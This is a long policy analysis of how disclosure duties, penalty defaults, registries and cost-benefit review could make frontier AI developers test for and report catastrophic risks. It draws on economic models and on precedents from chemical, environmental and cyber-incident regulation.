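Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that anyone can easily check. A buyer can weigh a diamond but can't easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) say in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies are so opaque about their testing that outsiders struggle to verify their safety claims. The companies themselves, or evaluators they hire, do most of the checking.

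Where buyers can't check quality, Grossman suggests that a warranty can reveal it, because buyers will suspect a seller who won't promise full compensation for a breakdown. But no developer can credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The nuclear industry has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance they can get, although an accident could do far more damage.

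Publishing may also help competitors. In the example of five developers that have all tested, suppose each point of apparent risk costs a developer $10 million in sales, while publishing gives away know-how worth $12 million. The developer rated 1 would publish, and then the one rated 2. The developer rated 3 would gain only $10 million by distinguishing itself from those rated 4 and 5, so it would not publish. A regulator would learn the specific ratings of only the two safest developers. Commercial spaceflight companies also gave trade secrets as one reason for not sharing safety data.

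For catastrophic risks, the most important failure is probably that the victims may not be customers. A business might pay more for a model that keeps its data private, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less useful to a stranger planning a cyberattack on somebody else. The developer therefore earns nothing by publishing a good test result about cyberattacks and loses nothing by staying silent. Polinsky and Shavell add that companies have an extra reason to disclose risks that customers can reduce for themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals. So developers are likely to volunteer more about flaws their customers can work around than about dangers to everybody else, which are the main concern of the frontier AI laws.

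### Failing to find out

A company may also lack the information because it never looked for it. A duty to disclose can make a developer report dangers it has found, but it does not produce information about dangers the developer never tested for.

Companies can be ignorant on purpose. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though operators followed the formal procedures.

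Companies can also have too little reason to investigate a risk even if they would welcome the answer. Information about a shared risk is a public good, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is hard to keep others from benefiting. Suppose five developers train their models in similar ways, and a $10 million test would reveal a flaw in all of them. If finding the flaw would save each developer $4 million and the public $100 million, the test is worth running, but no developer would pay for it alone. Each would rather wait for another to do it. They might agree to split the cost, since the test would save them $20 million in total. But if the test cost $50 million, they wouldn't pay for it even together, although it would still be well worth it to society.

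A company with no rivals can also test too little, because it doesn't capture all of its customers' gains from better information. Polinsky and Shavell show that if demand falls in a straight line as price rises, and the company has to disclose what it finds, a test is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. They construct a case where the company values the test more than society does, because knowing the risk lets it get more money from its keenest customers. But they expect that companies will usually test too little.

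### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

When disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish a good test result and withhold a bad one. If it has to publish either, testing becomes less attractive, and it may choose not to test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied testing and disclosure in 1985 for the case where tests are free. Joseph Farrell in 1986 and Steven Shavell in 1994 observed that companies have more reason to seek information when they don't have to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell showed that a disclosure duty can reduce testing enough to leave society worse off.

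This example comes from the paper's appendix, with 200 AI companies added here to make the numbers easier to follow. Each company sells a model that can harm only its users. Before counting the harm, the model is worth $5 to 90% of potential customers and $7 to the other 10%. There is a 25% chance that the model does each user $4 of harm and a 75% chance that it does each user $6 of harm, and only a test can show which. The test costs 20 cents per potential customer for half the companies and $1 per potential customer for the rest.

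Suppose first that companies have to disclose their results. Customers expect an untested model to cause $5.50 of harm, so only the 10% buy it, at $1.50, and the company earns 15 cents per potential customer. If a test shows $4 of harm, the company can sell to everyone at $1. If the test shows $6, the company can sell only to the 10%, also at $1, and earns 10 cents. Testing would bring in an average of 32.5 cents, which is 17.5 cents more than not testing. Since the test costs at least 20 cents, no company runs it.

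If disclosure is voluntary, the companies with cheap tests do run them. Of these 100 companies, 25 get a good result and publish it, while 75 get a bad one and stay silent alongside the 100 that never tested. Customers realise this and expect a silent company's model to do $5.71 of harm:

(100 × 5.50 + 75 × 6) / 175 = 5.71

The 10% will pay only $1.29 for such a model, so a silent company earns 12.9 cents per potential customer. Testing now brings in an average of 34.6 cents, 21.8 cents more than not testing, which just covers the cost of testing. Half of the rise in this gain from 17.5 to 21.8 cents comes from being able to hide a bad result, and half from customers' suspicion of companies that have nothing to show.

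| | Voluntary disclosure | Duty to disclose | Duty to disclose, plus duty to run cheap tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to a company | 21.8 cents | 17.5 cents | 17.5 cents |
| Companies that test | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Good results published | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Bad results published | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Average net benefit to society, per potential customer | 16.3 cents | 15 cents | 16.3 cents |

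Adding a duty to test restores the lost tests. Each company that has to test loses 2.5 cents, but the information is worth 22.5 cents to society. Customers do no better than under voluntary disclosure, because in this example a bad result doesn't change who buys the model. A regulator does much better, because she sees all 100 results when companies must both test and disclose, compared with only the good results under voluntary disclosure and none under a duty to disclose alone.

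The duty to test has to be selective, because if it also covered the other 100 companies, each would pay $1 for information worth 22.5 cents. Polinsky and Shavell think regulators often know too little to make that selection well, and note that existing testing rules are narrow. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

A duty to disclose doesn't always discourage testing. If 80% of the models did only $4 of harm, the test would be worth 22 cents to a company even with a duty to disclose. The same companies would then test under either rule, and the duty would raise the average benefit to society from 70 cents to 79. The disincentive matters only for tests that are barely worth running. AI developers will probably continue to run the tests they need to improve their products, whatever they have to disclose. They can more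 easily drop expensive searches for dangers to third parties. SB 53 partly creates a duty to test, because large developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer can respond by promising fewer tests.

All of this shows only that AI developers might avoid testing. Showing that they do would require evidence that a developer had cancelled or narrowed a test because it feared disclosure or a lawsuit, and companies have little reason to keep such records. The indirect evidence is mixed. Fukushima suggests that organisations facing catastrophic risks sometimes avoid finding out about them. But Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety records reduce a careful developer's exposure to liability, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said this about nuclear operators. They also mention a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner was at fault for not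 fitting a working radio receiver, even though most owners didn't. By analogy, a court might hold a developer negligent for skipping a cheap test, even if its competitors skipped it too.

### Economic models of compulsory AI testing

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled what compulsory testing would do when an AI system can harm people who don't use it. In their model, a developer chooses how novel to make its system, and more novel systems have more uncertain harms. It can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a few users first, which reveals the harm. With u for the system's usefulness, H for the harm to each person and N for the number of households, society would want a release only if

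H ≤ u / (N + 1)

The developer is only one of the many people harmed and ignores the harm to everyone else, so it releases the system whenever H ≤ u. With a million households, it would tolerate about a million times as much harm as it should.

Compulsory testing therefore isn't enough by itself. A developer that learns its system is harmful will still release it unless the harm it would suffer itself outweighs the profit. Requiring a regulator's approval isn't enough either, because the developer still builds systems that are too risky.

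Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem in this version, but only if they could afford it. When their payments can't exceed their revenue, they ignore the worst outcomes and release systems too readily without testing. Combining this limited liability with compulsory testing works well because the test reveals the harm before release. A developer that would then have to hand over all its revenue has no reason to release the system, and one whose revenue covers the damage makes the same choice as society would. However, testing briefly delays systems that were safe enough to release immediately.

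In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) concluded that liability can fail even when developers can afford to pay. They assumed that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that regulators can't observe by how much. A developer that is sure its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, so liability doesn't deter it. A tax on expected harm could correct for this if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. The best policy in this version is a compulsory trial with a limit on the number of users, after which the regulator approves or withdraws the system.

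In the earlier version, approval alone failed because developers could choose how novel to make their systems. They don't have that choice in this version, so the two results are compatible. A regulator worried about both optimism and excessive novelty might want testing, approval and liability.

In the newer version, developers that worry about harm to themselves do run trials voluntarily, and Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example. But such developers include too many people. The best number of trial users is

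n = κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here κ is the number of users needed to reveal the risk for certain, and α, which is less than 1, determines how the chance of learning something grows with the size of the trial. Λ is the expected later benefit of the information divided by the expected net cost of each trial user. Developers overestimate Λ because they ignore most of the harm and are too optimistic about the rest. If α is 0.5, a developer whose estimate of Λ is 50% too high will run a trial 2.25 times as large as it should be, unless the trial is already at its maximum size.

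The 2026 model assumes that everyone sees the trial's results, so it leaves out the problem that Polinsky and Shavell studied. It also leaves out the fixed costs of testing. In practice, a developer could run a weak test, or hide a bad result if no law required it to report one, so compulsory testing would still need a reporting duty. However, neither California nor New York makes release depend on approval, so a developer that reports an alarming result can still release the AI model unless its own framework forbids it.

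## Legal rules that force information out of firms

A frontier developer can satisfy most American reporting duties with little testing. To get more information, lawmakers can use an information-forcing rule, which leaves a firm worse off if it stays ignorant or silent than if it investigates and discloses what it finds.

### Penalty defaults

The idea of using legal rules to force out information comes from contract law. When a contract leaves out a term, a court has to supply one, and the obvious choice is the term most people would have chosen. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes supply a "penalty default", a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party raises the issue before signing to avoid it.

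Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a replacement crankshaft, and the miller who needed it sued for the profits he lost while his mill stood idle. The court held that he couldn't recover them unless the carrier had known about his special circumstances. Suppose a delay costs most customers £10 but costs this miller £1,000. If carriers had to pay for every loss, he could keep quiet and send his crankshaft at the ordinary price. Under the court's rule, he would bear the £1,000 loss himself if he kept quiet, so he has a reason to tell the carrier. The carrier can then charge more or take more care.

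Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006) extended the idea to regulation. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh requirement that a firm can escape by winning approval for an alternative, ideally one that protects the public at least as well. To win approval, the firm has to reveal what it knows and may have to do new research.

A plain order to disclose leaves more of the work to the state, which has to know what to ask for, notice omissions, and prove them. If the chance of being caught is p and the fine is F, the expected cost of silence is only p × F. Under a penalty default, a silent firm bears the full cost of the default, and nobody has to catch it. Suppose testing a model and reporting the results would cost a developer $15 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to test, even if it were certain to be caught. If the model would earn $100 million,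 a rule keeping it off the market until the regulator was satisfied would persuade the developer to test, as long as it saw more than a 15% chance of satisfying the regulator.

A penalty default also fixes one problem with voluntary disclosure. Developers with bad test results can normally stay silent and pass for developers that never tested. If the law treats an untested model like a dangerous one, neither hiding bad results nor skipping the test helps them.

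### Who pays for ignorance about chemicals

Three chemical laws show what happens when legislators put the cost of ignorance in different places.

| Law | If nobody has the data | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), 1976 version | The company can sell the chemical | The regulator has to justify a demand for tests |
| EU REACH regulation | The company can't sell more than a tonne a year | The company has to file safety data |
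| California's Proposition 65 | The company has to warn people exposed to a listed chemical, or risk a lawsuit | The company has to show that the exposure is safe |

*Comment on Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap* quotes TSCA's preamble, which made the development of data "the responsibility of those who manufacture" chemicals. But the rest of the law didn't require manufacturers to test anything unless EPA told them to. EPA first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people had substantial exposure to it, so it often needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence.

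This rule keeps a regulator from ordering information when it may be most useful. In the earlier example, the 80%/20% report was worth $1.4 billion to a regulator with a prior of 10%, but she could not order it if she first had to show a probability of 20%.

Two decades later, there was still little data on many common chemicals. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stricter regulation, cites a 1998 EPA report on the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. EPA found no toxicity information for 43% of them, and a full set of basic information for only 7%.

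Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, argued that laws could produce more and better data if their drafters paid attention to the economics of research. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, described how existing laws instead discouraged research by failing to make firms assess the harm they might cause and imposing additional regulation on those that did. She added that when the stakes are high, firms also spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

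Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. EPA can now order tests when it needs information to evaluate a chemical, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. The law changed more for new chemicals, which a company could previously start producing after a 90-day review unless EPA stepped in. EPA now has to reach a decision on every new chemical, and if it has too little information to do so, it has to restrict the chemical in the meantime. Missing information therefore hurts a company that wants to sell a new chemical, but manufacturers of older chemicals still gain from delay because those chemicals stay on the market while EPA reviews them.

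In 2007, under the slogan "no data, no market", the EU made companies wholly responsible for providing safety data on chemicals. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year has to register it with safety data, and larger amounts require more data. By the last deadline for older substances, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

The quality of the data was much less impressive. The European Chemicals Agency checks every registration for completeness but only a fraction of them in depth, and it has found that most of those lacked required safety information. The agency chooses many of these because they look weak, so the share with missing information is probably lower among all registrations. One reason for the gaps is that a company may replace a test with an argument, for example that a similar chemical is harmless. A company that submits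 an empty form can't sell its chemical, but once it has registered, it can generally go on selling during a long correspondence with the agency about better data.

### What Proposition 65 produced

California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986, requires businesses to give "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they knowingly expose to a chemical the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business that doesn't can face a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and both the Attorney General and private citizens can sue. A business is exempt if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for cancer means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

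California's courts enforced this burden of proof. In a 2001 case, plaintiffs sued dentists for not warning patients that their fillings contained mercury. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings had harmed anybody, but the court ruled that the dentists would have to prove there was no significant risk.

Polluters had the added problem that they often couldn't tell exactly whom they were exposing or whether a newspaper notice was warning enough. Their one safe way out under Proposition 65 was to keep exposure below a numerical level that a state agency deemed safe, which removed the duty to warn. The agency had to set that level first, so firms that would normally have fought a new standard had a reason to provide the data for one. Karkkainen reports that California set nearly 300 standards this way, faster and more cheaply than conventional regulators. A review panel called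 this "100 years of progress" by federal standards.

The law also seems to have changed what firms did. Manufacturers took lead out of taps, crystal glasses and the foil on wine bottles. David Roe, who helped write the law, credits it with an 85% fall in California's airborne emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with a 50% fall nationally. Roe is not a neutral judge, and other laws and changing industry norms also helped to reduce emissions, so the law's contribution is hard to isolate.

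Proposition 65 is also famous for putting warning labels nearly everywhere. A label costs much less than proving an exposure safe, so a firm that isn't sure has good reason to print the label and skip the research. The data came mostly from cases where firms couldn't rely on a warning to protect them. The state also has to identify a chemical as hazardous before the law applies, so firms face no penalty for not knowing about the risks of unlisted chemicals. A similar law for AI would need a list of dangers that someone keeps up to date.

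### Defaults that go unenforced, or that firms avoid

A harsh rule forces out information only if the government enforces it. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to harm protected animals, which can include destroying their habitat. In 1982 Congress allowed exceptions for landowners who won approval for a conservation plan. For years few applied, because plans cost more than they seemed likely to bring in, and the government enforced the ban so unevenly that many landowners could build quietly and hope to avoid penalties. In the 1990s Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt used a threatened songbird, the California gnatcatcher, to put development across much of southern California at risk. By September 2001 landowners and officials had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres, with detailed data on species and habitats that the government could hardly have collected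 itself. Some landowners called this extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the line between the two is fine.

Firms may also find ways to avoid a reporting rule without producing any information. American federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement before doing anything that would significantly affect the environment. To avoid this, they often add protective measures that bring the expected effects below "significant", then write a much shorter assessment. The measures are probably good for the environment, but nobody studies the full range of effects or alternatives. An AI law that required costly reports only on dangerous models could likewise make models safer without giving the regulator much information.

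Legislators can also set a default that takes effect if the regulator doesn't act. In 1984 Congress wrote severe restrictions on dumping hazardous waste in landfills that would apply unless EPA issued its own rules by a fixed date. None of the American AI laws includes such a deadline. If strict rules on frontier models were due to start in California in 2029 unless an agency had written better ones, that agency would have a strong reason to read the incident reports.

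### The AI laws, clause by clause

Most of the AI reporting duties are plain orders to disclose.

| Duty | What silence costs a large developer | Who chooses what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | A fine, at most $1m for a first violation | The developer |
| Evaluation results with each new model (California, New York) | The same | The developer |
| Incident report (California) | The same, but nothing if the developer never discovers the incident | The law defines the incidents, and the developer decides how hard to look |
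| Ownership statement (New York) | It can't operate in the state | The law, but it covers nothing about risk |
| Model evaluations (EU) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | The developer, within protocols that have to reflect the state of the art |
| Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations (EU) | The heavier duties apply | The developer, which can try to show that its model is an exception |

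California's penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to silence. It may even encourage vagueness, because a developer that makes few specific claims is less likely to make a false one.

The EU comes closest to a penalty default. A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold has to accept the heavier duties or persuade the European Commission that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. A provider that doesn't follow the Code of Practice has to show that it complies by other adequate means. The EU also requires evaluations, so a provider can't lawfully avoid a bad result by not testing. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. But the provider still has a lot of freedom in choosing which tests to run and how thoroughly to test the model.

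### Registration as a condition of operating

Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes a national registry of frontier models. Before deploying a model in the country, a developer would have to register it and tell the government, in confidence, the model's size, its training data, what tests the developer has run, and what the developer knows about its capabilities and risks. Hadfield justifies the registry almost purely by the government's need for information about frontier models before it can decide whether and how to regulate them.

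Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties, as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. The state then wouldn't have to find every unregistered model itself, and foreign developers would have to register too if they wanted customers. The government could also stop a model from being used by suspending its registration. This would be less effective for models with published weights, since not everyone running a copy would be a commercial buyer.

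Registration would penalize developers much more heavily for withholding information than California's fines do, but Hadfield's registry wouldn't require any particular test. A developer that had tested little could truthfully report that it knew little and still register. Developers would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent disclosure, but Europe's experience with chemicals suggests that a regulator who demands complete files will get them, though not necessarily with good data.

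The power to suspend partly makes up for this. Hadfield gives the example of a developer that discloses a dangerous capability its competitors haven't tested for. The government could then suspend the competitors' models, and presumably restore them once they had been tested for it. But a developer would still have little reason to be the first to discover such a capability if doing so could get its own model suspended.

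Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that the criteria for registration may not track risk, and that a registry would have to cope with large numbers of models and with developers who evade it. Hadfield's answer to the first concern is that her threshold is meant to mark the point beyond which the government doesn't know what a model can do, rather than a level of risk, and that the government can move it as it learns. This is a fair answer if registering imposes little burden, but it becomes less convincing as the duties attached to registration grow.

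### Asking for proof of safety

A stricter law could forbid an activity unless the developer proved it safe, as Proposition 65 does with exposure to listed chemicals. For example, developers might have to keep a new model off the open internet until they showed that it wouldn't carry out cyberattacks on its own.

But nobody knows how to prove this. Drug companies can draw on an established science of clinical trials, whereas adversarial testing of AI models is currently "largely ad hoc and constantly shifting", according to Hadfield. Guha and colleagues similarly find no technical consensus on the standards a regulator would apply. Requiring proof that no one could give would amount to a ban, but if the regulator accepted weak proof to avoid this, careless developers could pass as easily as careful ones.

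Lawmakers can reduce the problem by asking for things developers can demonstrate, such as secure storage of model weights or a particular score on a given test. An agency could publish these standards one at a time, as California did for chemicals. Developers who wanted to escape the default would then have a reason to help write the standards and to supply the evidence for them at the same time.

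Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest letting private regulators, licensed by the government, choose the tests. The government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The private regulators would compete to design tests for that outcome, and each developer would have to choose a regulator and follow its requirements. Developers would no longer choose the measurements themselves, but because they could choose their regulator, the government would have to watch for regulators that win customers by being lenient.

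### Rewarding disclosure with less liability

A law can also reward firms for disclosing dangers. Under one version, developers would be liable for harm from a danger they had disclosed beforehand only if they had been careless, but strictly liable (liable even if they had been careful) for harm from a danger they hadn't disclosed. The miller in *Hadley* faced a similar incentive, since he could claim his lost profits only if he had told the carrier about them. Spaceflight companies said they didn't volunteer data partly because they worried about its legal protection, so limiting liability in this way might persuade some firms to share more.

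Developers might disclose every conceivable risk in general terms, as businesses do with Proposition 65 labels. To be useful, the rule would have to limit liability relief to specific disclosures, such as a test result with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The incentive to disclose is also weakest for catastrophes, because a developer that couldn't pay for the damage gains little from being relieved of liability for it.

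### A menu instead of a uniform duty

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer thinks uniform disclosure rules are the wrong approach. In his Wall Street Journal column *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), he calls the present rules "vast, fragmented and largely incoherent" and cites New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports as one example. A regulator often can't observe a company's real costs, motives or behaviour, and the company knows this and acts strategically. Requiring every company to file the same form creates paperwork without showing which companies are safe.

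One proposal is to let companies choose between two regimes. They could give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter regulation, or keep their secrets and accept strict liability for the harm they cause. Safe companies should choose the audit and risky ones should avoid it, so the regulator can learn about a company's risk from its choice.

Whether this works depends on how good the audit is. Suppose a safe developer expects to cause $30 million of harm and a risky one $200 million. An audit costs $10 million, and a developer that fails it pays a penalty of F million dollars. If the audit fails 80% of risky developers and 2% of safe ones, the safe developer chooses the audit when

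10 + 0.02F < 30

and the risky one chooses liability when

10 + 0.8F > 200

Any penalty between about $238 million and $1 billion meets both conditions. But if the audit failed 20% of safe developers, safe developers would accept the audit only if the penalty were below $100 million. That is too low to keep risky developers away, so no penalty would separate the two groups. With these figures, a penalty can separate them only if a risky developer is more than 9.5 times as likely to fail as a safe one, and nobody knows whether any existing audit of catastrophic risk is that accurate.

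Catastrophes make the menu harder to design because the harm can exceed what developers are able to pay. If they could pay for only a tenth of it, the safe developer would expect to pay $3 million under liability and the risky one $20 million. The safe developer would then refuse even a perfect audit, because the fee alone is $10 million. A menu also reveals only how safe developers believe they are, so a reckless company that thought itself safe would choose the audit, and the regulator would have to rely on the auditor to catch it.

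Fryer's evidence against the current rules is also rather thin. He says he is working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because of legal exposure, even though the algorithms gave more meritocratic results than human judgement alone. That is a drawback of liability for discrimination, and it doesn't show that incident reports are uninformative. An office that learns of a theft of model weights within 72 hours gets new information, even if every developer uses the same form. His criticism fits safety frameworks better, since careful and careless developers can publish similar promises.

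### Blocked products and unread paper

The most serious drawback of a strict default is that it may keep useful products off the market. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 people feared amateurs would soon use synthetic biology to make new pathogens at home. Most of the amateurs turned out to be beginners learning the basics. A law that made them prove their work safe would probably have stopped many of them and prevented little harm.

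With the figures from the earlier example, a strict default, which applies the strict rule to any developer that stays silent, is better than no rule only if at least 82% of developers report. This assumes that each developer's model presents the regulator with the same choice, with a 10% probability of high risk, and that silence is unrelated to risk. The expected cost is $6 billion with no rule and $11 billion with the strict rule. With the 80%/20% report, it is $4.9 billion, including $0.3 billion for the reporting itself. The necessary share would be lower if the silent developers were mostly the dangerous ones, as the theory of penalty defaults predicts.

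Lawmakers can limit the damage by asking for less proof where less is at stake. REACH does this according to how many tonnes of a chemical a firm makes or imports each year, and the AI laws could use revenue or the number of users. But the threshold has to roughly match the risk, and a small AI model may be more dangerous than a large one.

Firms may also respond to a demand for information by supplying far too much of it. Wagner (2011), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, points out that American administrative law has no rules to control the flow of information into agencies, and that some of its doctrines give participants an incentive to overwhelm the agencies. If the regulator in the example could read only a tenth of the reports and couldn't tell which ones mattered, their average value would fall from $1.4 billion to $0.14 billion, less than the $0.3 billion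 they cost. A penalty default could make this worse, because a firm trying to escape a harsh rule will send everything that might help.

A penalty default gives the regulator a remedy for unclear filings, because she can keep the restriction in place until the firm answers her question clearly and briefly. Under an ordinary disclosure order, she would have to prove that a 2,000-page filing broke the law, whereas under a default the firm has to persuade her, so being unclear hurts the firm. Regulators could abuse this power by calling every inconvenient filing unclear, so developers would need a deadline for the regulator's decision and a right to appeal it.

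## How cost-benefit review treats rules whose benefit is information

Before a US federal agency can require companies to report information, it usually has to persuade the White House that the benefits of the reports justify the costs. Agencies have done this for greenhouse gases, cyberattacks and, in a 2024 proposal, frontier AI models. Their analyses estimate the costs in some detail but include very little about the value of the reports.

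### Circular A-4

Executive Order 12866 has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees the process (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). OMB's guidance for the analysis is called Circular A-4.

The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 text on 31 January 2025, and OMB reinstated it in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version still seems to apply in late 2026.

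That version covers "economically significant" rules. *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (Graham 2004) describes these as generally rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. An AI reporting duty that cost developers $50 million a year could fall below this threshold unless the agency also counted a large value for the information, which is the figure it is least likely to have.

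The 2003 circular discusses the value of information. If uncertainty could change the conclusion about a rule, the agency should consider doing more research first. An agency that goes ahead anyway should explain why the cost of the research, including any harm from the delay, would exceed its value. This advice covers research an agency might do before it writes a rule. With a reporting duty, the rule itself produces the information, and the circular has no specific method for valuing it.

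*The Value of Information* (Masinter, 2020) describes value of information as essentially cost-benefit analysis applied to the decision to gather more information. Masinter wants to use it to limit how much an agency must find out about a project's environmental effects before the project can go ahead. An agency could also use it to decide how much information to ask companies for.

When an agency can't put a value on an important benefit, the circular recommends a break-even analysis, which works out how large the benefit must be for the rule to cover its costs. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of a water quality rule that costs $105 million a year, which breaks even if cleaner rivers are worth about 80 cents a year to each American household. Most people can judge whether cleaner rivers are worth that much to them, but would find it harder to judge what a quarterly report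 on an AI model's test results is worth.

A second kind of review leaves out benefits. During his first term, Trump gave agencies a budget for the regulatory costs they could impose and told them to remove two regulations for each new one. Shapiro, in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, objects that neither requirement accounted for benefits. The January 2025 order raised the number of regulations to be removed from two to ten. Under such a budget, a reporting duty that saves billions by preventing a bad rule counts the same as one whose reports nobody reads, if both cost companies the same amount.

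### The practical utility test

Reporting duties also have to pass a test under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. An agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people or companies needs OMB's approval, which lasts at most three years. Without it, the agency can't penalise anyone for failing to respond. OMB must decide whether the information will have "practical utility", which its regulations define as "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential" usefulness. That depends partly on whether the data will be accurate and whether the agency can process them in time to use them.

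The practical utility test is close to the conditions under which a report has informational value, but it sets no minimum for how useful the information must be. An agency can meet it by describing a plausible use, without saying which decision might change or how likely that change is. OMB approves the great majority of requests to collect information.

The act covers only federal agencies, so California didn't have to apply this test to SB 53. If it had, the state would have needed to explain what its Office of Emergency Services would do with incident reports, given that the office can't write safety rules. Alerting police to an emergency would probably have counted as a practical use. The state would have had a harder time showing a practical use for the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

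### Greenhouse gases

In 2009, at Congress's direction, EPA required large sources of greenhouse gases to report their emissions every year. EPA expected about 10,000 facilities to report, at a total cost of $132 million in the first year and $89 million a year after that, including $17 million a year for the government's own work.

EPA said the benefits were very difficult to quantify and reviewed the literature on them instead. It expected government to benefit most when developing future climate policies, which is an informational justification. As an example, it cited the European countries that lacked accurate data for individual facilities when they set up their carbon market and issued permits for about 15% more emissions than companies were producing.

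EPA could have turned that example into a rough break-even estimate. If a future climate policy cost $10 billion a year, the data would justify their cost by making the same cut in emissions 0.9% cheaper. EPA would still have had to guess how likely Congress was to adopt such a policy. Congress didn't create a national carbon market, but in 2022 it enacted a charge on methane from oil and gas facilities, based on the data those facilities reported. It has since postponed the charge to 2034.

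In September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end the duty to report greenhouse gas emissions for 46 source categories, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Some oil and gas operations would stay in the programme but wouldn't have to report until 2034. EPA announced that the repeal would save companies up to $2.4 billion, but the announcement included no figure for the value of the lost data. The analysis of the repeal is therefore as one-sided as the analysis of the original rule.

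The repeal was still not final in autumn 2026. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that EPA had more than 50,000 comments to consider and had moved the deadline for 2025 data to March 2027. Two environmental groups sued over that extension on 22 October. Some businesses asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme, and senators from both parties warned that ending it could hurt investment in carbon capture and make American energy exports less competitive. So some people wanted the data for reasons that had little to do with future regulation. Colorado's own programme relied on EPA's reporting software, and the state had to write its own forms when the software wasn't ready.

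### Cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would give them 72 hours to report an attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. About 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

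CISA estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the federal government. It expected about 210,000 reports in that time, so the government would spend about $5,700 on each. This is one of the few official estimates that include the cost of receiving and using reports as well as writing them.

CISA described the benefits mostly in words. It expected to warn other potential victims sooner and to learn more about how attackers operate. These benefits are largely direct and somewhat easier to value than better regulation. If a major attack costs $5 billion, a reporting duty that costs about $245 million a year breaks even by preventing one every 20 years.

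CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and a later target of September 2026, then sent the final rule to OMB on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still there on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

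One reason for the delay was the number of objections. Commenters worried that CISA's broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with minor reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Counting the hours companies spend on reports misses this problem. Every minor report makes the serious ones harder to find, so an extra 10,000 minor reports could have negative value even if they took companies no time to write.

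### The Commerce Department's AI proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring frontier developers to report to it (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have covered companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to within six months, as well as owners of very large computing clusters. They would have had to notify the department every quarter and then answer its questions about training plans, security and adversarial test results within 30 days.

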